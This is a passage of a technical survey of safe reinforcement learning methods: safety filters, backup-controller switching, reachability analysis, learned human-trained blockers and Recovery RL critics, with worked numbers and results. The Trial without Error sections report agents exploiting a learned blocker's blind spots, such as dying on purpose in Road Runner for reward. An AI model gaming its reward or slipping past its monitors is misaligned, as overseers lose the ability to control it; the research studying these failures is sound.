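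This structure makes it possible to check the trained filter. Yin and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system in a given safe set, whatever the generator proposes, if the minimum of a certain mathematical expression is not negative. A computer can often calculate a lower bound on that minimum. The theorem covers only systems with linear dynamics and assumes that the filter solves its programme exactly, so the solver has to run until it converges. The check also uses the system's equations, so the method works without a model only during training.

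The tests included a pole on a moving cart, with noise added to the proposed commands. The table shows the percentage of steps across 100 episodes that broke a limit.

| Filter | Balancing, noise 5 | Balancing, noise 8 | Tracking, noise 5 | Tracking, noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67% | 85.31% | 23.31% | 97.33% |
| Predictive filter with a given model | 0% | No solution | 68.08% | No solution |
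| Ordinary neural network | 7.37% | 9.56% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Learned quadratic programme | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one column, the predictive filter caused nearly three times as many violations as no filter. It used a linear approximation of the cart, while the simulator used the full nonlinear equations. Yin and colleagues also blame its short planning horizon, which can let the system drift into states from which it can't recover. The learned filter's counts of zero violations are experimental results that the theorem doesn't guarantee, because it doesn't cover nonlinear systems like this one.

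*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies the one-constraint formula to a four-legged robot. A critic that predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet over a fixed number of future steps replaces the measured signal. The slopes describe how each part of the action changes that prediction. The filter is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected action, and the generator learns to propose actions that need less correction.

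Five copies of the critic make separate predictions, and the filter uses a pessimistic average. But the correction itself gets smaller as the copies disagree more:

*u* = *u*₀ + *a* · max(0, *c* − *a*·*u*₀) / (‖*a*‖² + σ²/λₛ).

In this formula, *u*₀ is the proposal, *a* contains the slopes, *c* is the lowest acceptable value of *a*·*u*, σ is the disagreement between the critics, and λₛ is a penalty on leaving the constraint unmet. Greater disagreement reduces the correction, but with the published penalty of 1,000, the reduction is small unless the disagreement is large or the action barely affects the prediction. The filter of Cheng and colleagues instead requires a larger margin when uncertainty is higher.

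The robot learned on flat ground in a simulator and then faced pushes, noisy commands and uneven ground. With the filter, it completed more episodes than it did using the same learning algorithm without a filter or with a learned barrier function. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked better than looking 50 steps ahead, which made the filter too cautious. In the tests with pushes, the critic classified only 62% of episodes correctly on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. Ju and colleagues give no safety theorem, so these results support only a claim of fewer falls in simulation.

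*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) trains a network to map unsafe actions to safe ones. The network learned from 100,000 examples collected by a random policy in Safety Gymnasium, about half of them unsafe. As with Dalal's layer, the system has to take unsafe actions before the filter exists. An action is labeled safe if it causes no immediate violation, so the labels don't show whether a later violation has become unavoidable. The method was more cautious than its competitors and sometimes earned much less reward.

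### When no permitted correction exists

A single linear constraint always has a solution if the action can affect the signal and there is no limit on the action's size. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a closed-form correction of this kind and describes it as always feasible. But real motors have limits. Suppose each component of an action must lie between −1 and 1, and a disturbance has pushed the signal in the earlier example up to 1.6. If the generator proposes 1 for the first component, the formula returns −1.2, which the motor cannot deliver. Even the lowest allowed value, −1, leaves the predicted signal at 1.1.

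*CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotor drones, has to satisfy five constraints with three torques. If no solution exists, it applies the generator's original action, limited to what the motors can deliver. In this example, the same rule would execute the proposal of 1 and raise the signal to 2.1. This limit protects the hardware from impossible commands, but the constraints stop affecting the action just when the drone is in trouble.

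Cheng and colleagues let the filter miss the barrier condition by an amount ε but penalize ε very heavily, so the filter comes as close to meeting the condition as the motors allow. In the example, this filter would choose −1. Their theorem then gives a weaker guarantee that if ε never exceeds a maximum ε_max, the system stays in a larger set, where *h* is at least −ε_max/η. With η = 0.2 and ε_max = 0.02, *h* can fall to −0.1. The maximum must also hold throughout the extra region, and nobody can check that without knowing how the system behaves there.

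Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter network to handle both cases. A safety critic estimates the peak harm, which is the worst violation that would follow an action if the system then behaved as safely as possible. The filter minimises

(size of the change)² + λ · max(0, predicted peak harm + margin).

A large λ pushes the filter towards the nearest safe action if one exists. If every action fails the test, the second term pushes it towards the action with the least predicted harm. The proof shows that an exact solution comes within *D*²/λ of the lowest predicted harm, where *D* is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For 29 joints with commands between −1 and 1, *D*² is 116, so λ = 1,000 would bring the predicted harm within 0.116 of the minimum. A trained network only approximates the exact solution.

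The first section's result for perfect filters also applies here, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that it is not a guarantee for the filter they use. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had a measured safety rate of 99.95% while walking near a protected region, and it kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. In another test, the researchers pushed the robot when it was near a region representing a person. After a light push, it regained its balance without entering the region. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person, although no part of its reward described such a fall. The researchers also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

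Choosing the least harmful action works only as well as the critic predicts harm. If the critic underestimates the harm of falling to the left, the filter will steer the robot to the left. Another solution is to permit a proposal only if a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, so that a safe action is always available.

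## Switching to a backup controller

Control engineers faced this problem before learned policies were common, when they wanted to try new control software on a running machine. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture to address it in the 1990s. Simplex runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but is too complex to verify. The other is simple and performs worse, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A decision module sends the complex controller's commands to the machine while the machine is well inside that set, and switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave it.

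Engineers need to prove only that the simple controller works from every state in the set and that the decision module always switches in time. As with the water-tank shield, neither proof depends on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a generator that is still learning. The engineers must still make sure that a fault in the complex controller's software cannot stop the other two from running, for instance by using up processor time.

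### Model predictive shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) uses simulation to determine when the decision module should switch. The method assumes that the engineers know the system's exact equations of motion. It also needs a set of invariant states, from which the backup policy is certain to keep the system safe forever. For a car near a wall, these are the states in which the car is standing still.

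At each step, the program simulates the generator's proposed action, followed by up to *N* steps of the backup policy. It accepts the proposal if the simulated system reaches an invariant state without entering a forbidden one. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for that step.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall and has no room to steer around it. The backup policy is full braking at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car from speed *v* within *v*²/10 metres. The generator proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The car would cover

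10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres

and reach 11 metres per second, from which it needs 12.1 metres to stop.

| Distance to the wall | Left after accelerating | Needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 14.75 m | 12.1 m | Accept |
| 12 m | 6.75 m | 12.1 m | Reject and brake |

Braking is still safe at 12 metres, because the car needs only 10 metres to stop from its current speed.

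If the car starts 20 metres away and the generator keeps proposing the same acceleration, the program rejects the second proposal because it would leave the car 9 metres from the wall at a speed that takes 14.4 metres to stop. The backup policy then brakes for four half-second steps, until the car is moving at 1 metre per second with 2.75 metres left. Accelerating now would bring the car to 2 metres per second with 2 metres left, and it would need 0.4 metres to stop. The program therefore accepts the proposal, and the generator regains control before the car stops.

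The proof is by induction. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy can reach an invariant state from it within *N* steps without a violation. The system starts in a recoverable state. At every later step, one of two things happens:

- The program accepts the proposal. The next state is recoverable, because the simulation has just confirmed it.
- The program rejects the proposal. The backup policy then takes the first step along a path that is known to reach an invariant state, and the rest of that path remains available.

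The system therefore visits only recoverable states, none of which are forbidden. The program confirmed a way to recover before accepting the last proposal, so it never has to search for one in an emergency. If the computer runs out of time during a simulation, it can reject the proposal and the proof still holds.

The water-tank shield required a calculation over every state before learning could start. Model predictive shielding follows a single path from the current state, so the computation at each step grows only in proportion to *N*. It can also handle unforeseen arrangements of obstacles, as long as the sensors locate them accurately.

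### What a weak backup costs

A weak backup policy makes the system slower but no less safe. If the car's backup brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 24.2 metres to stop from 11 metres per second, and the program rejects the acceleration even at 20 metres. A short simulation has a similar effect. Full braking from 11 metres per second takes 2.2 seconds, so a program that simulated only 2 seconds past the proposed action would also reject the acceleration.

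Bastani measured this drawback on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The backup policy combined an equilibrium policy, which kept the pole balanced near a standstill, with a recovery policy. An optimisation program calculated the region in which the equilibrium policy was certain to succeed. The recovery policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, tried to bring the cart back into that region. It needs no proof of success, because the shield checks in simulation that it will succeed before each use.

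In 100 random runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, every version stayed safe, even the generator without a shield. The shielded version did not travel as far as the unshielded one, and a shielded version with no recovery policy travelled least, because it could never leave the region around a standstill. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded generator spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while both shielded versions stayed safe. Bastani calculated the region from a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations, so the theorem does not strictly cover this test.

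The simulation also assumes that nothing disturbs the system. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances with a known distribution. Its backup controller plans a path with a tube around it, wide enough to contain the real path with high probability. Li and Bastani estimated the width of the tubes from sampled runs, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

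### The largest safe set under the worst disturbance

Simulating a backup policy can show that a state is safe under that policy, but a better policy might recover from more states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all the states from which some policy could keep the system safe, even under the worst disturbance within given limits.

The method uses a function *l*(*x*) that measures how far a state *x* is from violating a constraint, and is negative if it already does. It then treats safety as a game, much as the water-tank shield does. The controller tries to keep the lowest future value of *l* as high as possible, and the disturbance tries to push it down. The outcome under the best play on both sides is the safety function *V*(*x*). In discrete time, a program can compute it by repeating one calculation for every state:

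```
V₀(x)   = l(x)
Vₖ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of Vₖ(next state) )
```

After *k* rounds, the value is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee over the next *k* steps. When the values stop changing, the states with *V* ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

Suppose a slippery road can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, so

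*V* = distance to the wall − *v*²/8.

At 10 metres per second, *V* is 7.5 metres when the wall is 20 metres away and −0.5 metres when it is 12 metres away. Braking from 12 metres away passed the earlier check, but on this road the car could hit the wall.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) gave the learner full control while the safety function *V* is positive. When *V* falls to zero, the system takes the action that raises *V* fastest under the worst disturbance. A smaller correction would be enough if the model were exact, but the strongest one leaves more room for model error.

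The calculation covers a grid of states, so each added variable multiplies the amount of computation, as it does for shields. Once the program has stored the results in a table, looking up a value during operation is fast. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that divide a system into loosely connected parts, but they tested only a small model.

### Updating confidence from flight data

The safe set depends on the assumed range of disturbances, which can be too wide or too narrow. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the range from data with a Gaussian process, which Cheng and colleagues also used. At each grid point, the program takes the range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability, then computes *V* from these ranges.

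Recomputing *V* can take seconds or minutes, so the program also needs a faster check between updates. With every new measurement, it recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the range used to compute *V*. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the state is well inside the safe set.

Suppose the program estimates the disturbance at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. The 95% range is −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.9 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the disturbance is within the old range drops to about 56%. With a threshold of 80%, the safe policy would take over.

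This check gives only a local guarantee. If the probability is 80%, the safe policy has at least an 80% chance of keeping *V* from falling at that moment, but this guarantees little about a whole flight. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which requires the range to be right only at all states where *V* equals a single value between zero and its current level. These states form a barrier that the safe policy can keep the system from crossing. Estimating the probability that such a barrier exists was difficult because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The experiments used the local check.

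### Three tests with quadrotors

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotor drones that learned to follow a changing target height. The drones had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed.

In the first test, the drone started in mid-air with all the learner's parameters at zero, so the learner immediately let it fall. The safe policy applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. For a while, the learner had control only for moments at a time. After about 40 seconds it got the drone to climb towards the target, and by 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target. The drone did not crash at any point in the test, and after those 60 seconds the safe policy took over only during steep descents towards the lower target height of 0.1 metres.

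The second test added the model updates. The drone began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. After 10 seconds of flight, the program took about 2 seconds to compute a new model from the data. That model was based on too little data and made the safe set too large. But the drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the predicted range, confidence in the model dropped, and the safe policy repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A third model, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the confidence check did not intervene again.

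In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. With the confidence check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air. Without the check, the drone hit the ground several times, even though its safety model allowed for disturbances of ±2 metres per second squared.

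*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, notes that the drone avoided crashes even though the safety analysis treated it as a single point. This is good evidence that a simple model can protect a real machine while it learns. However, Fisac and colleagues report individual flights but no failure rate, so their tests don't show how often the local check would fail.

### Blending instead of switching

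A switch gives full control to one controller at a time. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, instead mix two actions. Their method, RL-AR, combines a learner with a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead using an estimated model, carries out the first action and then plans again. The executed action is

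*a* = β · *a*(predictive controller) + (1 − β) · *a*(learner).

The weight β depends on the state and starts close to 1 everywhere. A small network then adjusts it to maximise the reward that the learner's critic predicts. Control can gradually pass to the learner in states with plenty of data, but it mostly stays with the predictive controller in rarely visited ones.

The researchers simulated a chemical reactor, a pole on a cart, and two models of blood glucose in a diabetic patient. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

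| Method | Glucose | Glucose, detailed model | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC, ignoring safety | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

The last three methods had no model in this comparison. When Tian and colleagues pretrained them on the estimated model, they failed less often, but only SEditor avoided failures completely, and only on the simpler glucose task. RL-AR also ended with much better control than the predictive controller alone. Its final score on the simpler glucose task was −1.37, compared with −4.55 for the predictive controller and −1.51 for SAC (higher is better).

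RL-AR never checks whether the blended action is safe. Its main theorem bounds how far the expected reward can differ from that of the predictive controller, but not the chance of a violation. Even a mixture of two safe actions can be dangerous. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average may go straight into it. In the braking example, a mixture of 90% full braking and 10% acceleration slows the car at 4.3 metres per second squared, so stopping from 10 metres per second takes 11.6 metres instead of the 10 metres needed with full braking.

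RL-AR also depends on the accuracy of the estimated model. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient to see how much error the method could tolerate. In the first 100 episodes, RL-AR failed only when both parameters were at most three-eighths of their estimated values. With the largest errors, it failed in all 100. The researchers traced every failure to the predictive controller, which relied on the inaccurate model. The learner could eventually correct for the model's errors, but only after failures that a real patient might not survive.

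### Correcting an action so that a backup remains possible

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) combines a backup test with the small corrections described in the previous section. Ordinary barrier functions can permit a command that is safe now but leaves the robot too little room to stop later. SAFTER predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop, and changes the command as little as possible so that the robot can still stop safely.

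A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot learned in simulation to walk between obstacles. The filter checks 120 points from a laser scanner at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which gives 2,400 future conditions. It combines the values of these and several other conditions into one number that is never higher than the lowest value. If this number is at least zero, every condition holds. The filter therefore only has to enforce one linear constraint, and a simple formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies it.

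On one graphics processor, the filter took 2.5 milliseconds to make a decision, compared with 30.5 milliseconds when a solver handled all the constraints separately. For 100 robots at once, the filter still took 2.5 milliseconds, while the solver took 2.5 seconds. This makes the filter practical during training, when the researchers ran 256 simulated robots in parallel.

They then tested the trained robots on unfamiliar maps, with 500 simulated runs per map and 30 runs on each of two real courses. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal. The barrier filter considers only the current state.

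| Method | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| SAC with a barrier filter | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

Looking ahead helped, but 38.6% of SAFTER's runs on the hard map still ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. These failures are consistent with the safety theorem, which covers a simplified robot with continuous corrections. The real filter updates its command ten times a second and checks the predicted stop only at 0.2-second intervals. In its model, the robot can stop from its top speed of 2 metres per second within 25 centimetres. The filter requires extra clearance at the end of the stop, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in how the robot's legs carry out the command, or obstacles hidden from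 the scanner.

### People who react to the machine

In a simulation that contains only the wall, full braking would count as a safe backup even if it caused a crash with a car behind, because the simulation leaves out how the driver behind reacts. Suppose another car follows 8 metres behind at the same 10 metres per second, and its driver takes one second to respond and then brakes just as hard. The second car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down, so it hits the first one.

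Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can treat other people as part of the disturbance. Because the disturbance in the game can respond to the controller's actions, the guarantee covers any human reaction within the assumed limits. But as with the robot in the busy room, wide limits can make the safe set very small or empty.

Learning the limits from data would make the machine less cautious, but Fisac and colleagues' framework assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state. People can change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. A pedestrian might wait for the car on the first day but step in front of it a week later, after learning that it always stops. Earlier data would then give false confidence. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent measurements more weight when conditions change slowly, but sudden changes are harder to handle. The drone had time to retreat from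 the fan because the airflow grew stronger as the drone descended, whereas a person who steps into the road may leave the car no time to brake.

SAFTER does not solve this problem either. When its filter predicts the stop, it treats the obstacles in each laser scan as stationary. Cinun and Hu state that the guarantee does not cover moving obstacles missing from the model, and they list moving obstacles as future work.

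## A human overseer replaced by a learned blocker

A backup check needs a model of how the surroundings will react, and nobody has an accurate model of people. But a person watching a machine can often recognise a dangerous action without such a model. Safety drivers, for example, take over from a self-driving car when they expect it to make a mistake. Watching a learning program throughout its training is difficult, because it may need 100 million frames to master one video game.

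In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues propose having a person oversee only the start of training. A classifier learns from the person's decisions and then takes over. The scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), comes from AI safety research and is meant to let a generator learn a task without a single catastrophe. A catastrophic action is one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while learning, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions define which actions are catastrophic, so nobody has to write a formula for them.

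### From the person to the blocker

At each step, the overseer sees the current state and the generator's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the generator receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. This way, the generator can learn that the proposal was bad without causing the harm. The program records every state and proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked the action.

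The blocker is a neural network trained on these records to estimate whether the person would have intervened, given the screen image and the proposed action. It stops every action whose score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold too high lets catastrophes through, while setting it too low blocks safe actions and may prevent the generator from learning. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the generator can learn the task.

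The person hands over once the blocker performs well on labelled examples it did not see in training. As with the robot that had not yet slipped, a clean record in a small test is weak evidence of safety. A blocker that catches all of 120 independent test catastrophes could still have a true miss rate as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence), even if later catastrophes resemble those in the test.

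The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it stops. In the game Pong, the replacement was always to move the paddle up. In Space Invaders, the blocker kept the generator's movement but removed the shot, and in Road Runner the generator had to choose again. The blocker never stopped the action it rated least dangerous, so the generator always had an option, though not necessarily a safe one.

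### Results in three Atari games

Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers themselves. They slowed the games down and watched for about 4.5 hours. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Losing an Atari game causes no real harm, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
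| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The Road Runner result is a 50-fold reduction, but at that rate a run of 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

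Saunders and colleagues present the scores as graphs and report that the generator mastered Pong and performed impressively in Space Invaders. Across the three games, HIRL learned faster and earned much more reward than a method that penalised catastrophes without blocking them. Evans's *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* gave less favourable draft results for Pong. The blocked generator scored slightly lower than the penalised one because the blocker also stopped some safe actions, but the penalised generator caused hundreds of catastrophes.

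The penalty-only method began with the same human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, its penalty was larger than any reward the generator could earn in an episode, but catastrophes never stopped in any of the three games. Saunders and colleagues attribute this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning that its recent training data no longer covers. Once the generator avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving penalties there, and further training can undo the avoidance.

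They tested this explanation by counting how often a trained Pong generator still proposed catastrophic actions. The rate was 0.012 per episode during learning and 0.003 with learning switched off. It was zero when learning was off and the generator always took its most probable action. While learning continued, the probability the generator assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The blocker therefore has to stay on after the generator has mastered the task.

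### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's character. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets the player repeat part of the level. A learner can earn more this way than by moving on to the harder Level 2, so it learns to die on purpose, which a perfect blocker would have prevented.

An early version of the blocker kept the death rate very low at first, apart from a few spikes. The generator earned less reward during those spikes, so the deaths were evidently ordinary mistakes. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Videos showed that the generator had found another way to die, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote.

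The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Saunders and colleagues presume that the first blocker failed in the corner because the corner looks different from the rest of the screen. They did not test this separately, and the improvement after the corrections suggests that wrong labels also contributed.

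### Why a generator that keeps learning finds the gaps

The blocker learns from the generator's actions early in training. As the generator improves, it reaches situations that did not come up in that early period, and the blocker's accuracy there is unknown.

Penalties also change which catastrophic actions the generator attempts. In a hypothetical case, the generator attempts 1,000 catastrophic actions and the blocker stops 999, a miss rate of 0.1%. If the penalties make the blocked kinds of action 100 times rarer and the missed kind stays as common, the generator will attempt about ten blocked actions for every one that gets through. The miss rate is then about 9%, although the blocker has not changed. This happens because the penalties apply only to actions that the blocker recognises.

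The number of catastrophes stays the same in this example, but it grows if an action the blocker misses also earns reward, because training then makes that action more frequent. Saunders and colleagues describe the Road Runner generator as randomly searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. This can happen without the generator having any representation of the blocker, since it only has to try the action once by chance and be rewarded.

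Pong shows that a blocker can work even against a generator trained to seek catastrophes, when the catastrophe is simple. The same blocker stopped every catastrophe by generators with other designs, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Evans's draft results suggest that the blocker may have learned a general rule about height, because it stopped every downward move inside the zone even though its training data had no examples of the paddle there. Road Runner was a harder test because the game kept rewarding the generator for exploiting the blocker's errors, whereas the Pong generator had been rewarded for catastrophes only in earlier training.

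As the generator learns, it can also stop producing examples that the blocker needs for training. In Space Invaders, the player starts at the left. After the overseer blocked shots at the left barrier, the generator stayed to the left of that barrier and didn't go under the other two for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples at all three barriers would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right.

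### The cost in human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was low because the generator often attempted catastrophes when it was first learning Pong. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Training the blocker therefore takes more human time when the generator is safer. If the researchers had started with a generator that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

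A similar problem arises when catastrophes are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. A learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human overseer would need at least a year to watch them. They conclude that their implementation would not scale to games like this, let alone more complex environments.

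The learned blocker saved human time in an easy game, though how much is less clear. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a short conference version of *Trial without Error*, state that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that watching all 5 million would have taken 125 hours. At that labelling speed, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure fits that speed if a person judges only every fourth frame, which is how often the generator chose an action.

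### Catastrophes that happen too quickly

The formula assumes that the person can intervene in time. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time for a human judgement at 0.1 seconds, which rules out tasks that are faster than this and can't be slowed down. *MILE* (2025) points out that a person overseeing a robot usually has to intervene before seeing its action, because it is hard and slow for a robot to show an action without taking it. The overseer must therefore predict the action as well as judge it.

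All the catastrophes in the Atari tests were also "locally avoidable", meaning that the player could still prevent them just before they happened. A truck already sliding on a slippery road is different, because the overseer can only prevent the crash by blocking the earlier acceleration. Evans suggests blocking well before an action becomes dangerous, which also leaves room for human error. But the overseer then has to know roughly where the safe set ends. Critics that predict risk several steps ahead are meant to learn this boundary from data.

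### Calling the person back

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human overseer could return whenever the generator enters an unfamiliar situation, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. They warn that the program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses when this can work. In the paper's model, a learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for the current situation. The learner never observes how risky its own actions were. Its performance is the probability that it avoids catastrophe over the whole run, and its regret is the mentor's probability minus its own.

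They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. This is true even under an assumption called local generalisation, which limits how much risk the learner adds by copying the mentor's action from a similar situation:

added risk ≤ *L* × distance between the two situations.

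If *L* is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, copying adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

The result changes under the further assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. An algorithm then exists whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same principle. Its learner acts alone in states close to earlier relevant queries and asks for help elsewhere. These guarantees depend on a suitable measure of similarity. The corner in Road Runner would trigger a call for help only if the measure placed it far from earlier examples. The learner also does only about as well as its mentor, so it can inherit the mentor's mistakes.

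### Later systems that need less human time

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained a blocker on data from a planner that used a learned model of the environment. After 1,000 labelled steps in a small island world, this blocker caught every catastrophic action in a held-out test, while a blocker trained on an ordinary learner's data caught 96%. The full system still had 22 catastrophes during training in that world, compared with 157 for the ordinary learner with its blocker, so the perfect test score evidently didn't carry over to the actions the generator tried later.

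Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) address outdated training data in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. Their program learns to predict when an expert would step in, and keeps updating this prediction by comparing the expert's recorded actions with what the generator would do now. With 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, the generator completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for an earlier method that asks for help in new or risky situations. The expert was a neural network, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when a human expert makes mistakes. The threshold for asking for help is set so that about 5% of the generator's proposals in stored states exceed it. This controls how often the generator asks, whereas Saunders and colleagues chose their threshold to avoid missing catastrophes.

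*GAINS* (2026) addresses human error by learning from inconsistent interventions. It estimates a range of possible returns for each action and chooses actions by the low end of that range. In simulation and on two real robotic systems, it trained more efficiently and explored more safely than existing intervention methods.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest recent reduction in human labour in *UniIntervene++*. Their robot arm learned five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler, which learns along with the generator, either leaves the generator in control or uses one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a planned sequence of movements. The program also makes the generator work unaided for short periods, because reliable help could hide the generator's progress.

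People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, in which an operator makes the corrections. The 0.77% excludes time someone spent ready to take over. The average success rate after training was higher, at 89.67% against 83.67%. The scheduler learns from task reward minus a penalty for using help. A person keeps a separate safety override, which Lin and colleagues report was needed mainly early in training.

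This system's predecessor, *UniIntervene* (2026), concludes that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. That may well be true of a robot arm folding towels, but it also means that these systems automate routine corrections and leave a person to prevent catastrophes, which is the job Saunders and colleagues wanted to automate.

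## Recovery RL and learned safety critics

The learned blocker in *Trial without Error* copied a person's judgement of individual actions, so the person had to know how early to step in. A safety critic can learn this timing from records of past violations, without a model of the environment or a person to judge each action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) paired such a critic with a learned backup policy.

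Recovery RL has two policies. The task policy, which is the generator, trains only to earn reward, and the recovery policy trains only to reduce the risk of a violation. At every step, the task policy proposes an action and a learned critic scores its risk. If the score is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that nobody has proved that the backup works or that the switch happens in time.

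### How the critic scores an action

Let *c* be 1 if the current state *s* is a violation and 0 if it is not. The critic's score for action *a* should satisfy

```
Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · (average of Q(s′, a′))
```

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the system takes there, and γ is the discount factor. A violation scores 1 and ends the episode. An action certain to cause a violation at the next step scores γ, and an action that can never lead to one scores 0.

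The action *a*′ comes from the whole system, including the recovery policy. The score therefore estimates the risk when the switch stays on for the rest of the episode. The critic learns from recorded steps, and each update moves its score for the recorded action towards the value on the right-hand side. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two copies of the critic and used the higher score, because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

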